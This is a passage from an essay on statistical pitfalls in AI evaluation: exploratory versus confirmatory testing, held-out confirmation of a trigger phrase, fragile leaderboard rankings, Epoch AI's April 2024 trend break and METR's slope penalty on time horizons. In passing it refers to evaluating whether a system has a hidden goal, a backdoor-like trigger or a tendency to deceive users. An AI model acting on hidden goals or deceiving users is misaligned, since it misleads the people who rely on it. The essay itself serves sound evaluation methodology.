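The history of earlier attempts is especially useful because it lets readers judge the size of the search. However, the template relies on researchers to report that history honestly. Waiting to test a claim on the next model would remove the need for trust, but it suits only general claims about language models. An evaluator who claims that one particular system has a hidden goal can't test the claim on its successor, which may behave differently. Test cases that another person writes after the registration would be a comparable safeguard for such a claim.

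### Exploration and held-out confirmation

Evaluators often can't specify a study in advance because they learn what to test for, including unexpected behaviours, by reading a system's outputs. Vaccaro's template allows for this by letting researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory.

The usual next step is to confirm the finding on data not used in the exploration. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments often have no equivalent of machine learning's held-out test set, because the prompts are the experiment. An evaluator can create one by writing extra scenarios and setting them aside, or by collecting new data afterwards.

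The second method is much more efficient when the search covers many alternatives. Suppose that one of the fifty phrases in Example B works. Each of these procedures has about a 5% chance of a false alarm when no phrase works:

| Procedure | Extra data | Chance of confirming the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Test all fifty phrases with a Bonferroni correction | none | 46% |
| Search half the data, then test the winner on the other half | none | 31% |
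| Search all the data, then test the winner on a new sample of the same size | 2% | 69% |

Splitting the existing data wastes half of it on forty-nine phrases that the evaluator has already discarded. A new sample for the winning phrase alone needs only one-fiftieth as much data as the original and gives the best chance of finding the trigger. Most AI systems can produce such a sample within hours, which is an advantage over research on people.

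A confirmation set works only once. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result, revises the prompt and tries the same set again, that set becomes part of the search. A confirmation set also can't correct an error that it shares with the search, such as a biased grader.

### Claims of best performance

Selective reporting also affects claims that a model is "state of the art", or better than all its rivals. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that such claims usually rest on a higher average score, while readers assume more than that. Oh checks three further properties for every pair of models on a leaderboard:

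- the average gap should exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks
- the higher-ranked model should win on more than 60% of the tasks
- reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks

Suppose model A beats model B by ten points on one task and loses by one point on each of nine others. A's average is 0.1 points higher, but A fails all three checks. Removing the one task A won would reverse the ranking.

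Oh applied the checks to the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards covering language, images, audio and other fields. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. In a closer look at MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims of superiority are concentrated. Using fewer or more subjects barely changed the failure rate.

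A pair counts as fragile if it fails any of three checks, which makes that label more likely than a single check would. But the threshold for the average gap is lenient. With 57 tasks, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of only 1.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. None of the checks corrects for the number of models compared, so a model's lead may be partly due to the winner's curse even if it passes all three.

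Oh proposes matching the wording of a claim to the evidence, which needs no new experiments. The last check is also useful for claims about behaviour. If an evaluator reports that a system tends to deceive its users, readers should know whether the tendency would disappear without two or three of the scenarios.

### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Searches and priors also affect measurements of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

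Epoch AI found that date by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the join and kept the one with the smallest errors. It then used BIC to compare the result with a single straight line. The broken line has four parameters to the single line's two, because the date counts as a parameter along with the change in slope. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 for the broken line.

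The comparison therefore at least partly allowed for the search. The published scores imply a best score of about 100. BIC divides this by 17, a factor of √17 for each of the two extra parameters, which gives about 5.9 (the difference from 5.7 comes from rounding). Trying 5,000 dates instead of 50 makes little difference, because neighbouring dates produce almost the same lines, as neighbouring rates did in Example A.

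But BIC treats the date like any other parameter, even though there is no date to estimate if progress never sped up. Davies analysed this situation. A rough version of Davies's calculation, which assumes evenly spaced points and independent errors, gives a p-value of 0.7% if the date was named in advance and about 4% if it was found by searching. Correcting for the search therefore weakens the evidence for a change but doesn't eliminate it. Successive records are also not fully independent, since each must exceed the one before.

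The date is much less certain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI later linked the faster trend to the first reasoning models, which came out in September 2024, just after that interval.

The analysis also compared few alternatives. Epoch AI notes that it did not include smooth exponential growth, which would also make a broken line fit better than a single straight one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, Epoch AI similarly acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, compares several curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. Three of four measures of capability showed faster progress than a single linear trend from 2023 onwards. This is stronger evidence that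 progress has sped up than the original comparison, and it does not depend on April 2024 as the turning point.

### METR's penalty on the slope

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the results of about 230 tasks:

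P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this as a mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

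Such a penalty has the same effect as a normal prior on β centred at zero, if the analyst reports the peak of the posterior. The prior favoured shallow curves, whether or not anyone believed β was small. METR's correction made the prior 100 times wider, which left it with practically no influence on the results.

A prior on the slope, β, changes the horizon because the strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, and the 50% point lies near the end of the data. If a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and β is 1, its horizon is 9 hours. If the prior lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes 11.5 hours. For a weak model that succeeds at 10% of ten-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 67 to 52 seconds. METR found this pattern in the real results, where estimates rose for strong models and fell for weak ones.

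A different prior might have improved the estimates. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which is the extreme case of pulling each slope towards the average. Of the curves METR tested, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Zero was therefore a poor centre for the prior, but shrinking the slopes towards one another, as a hierarchical model does, improved these predictions.

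Other choices mattered more than the penalty. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, was about 12 hours. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of these results stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR published all of these versions, though an analyst who wanted a particular figure could have reported only one.
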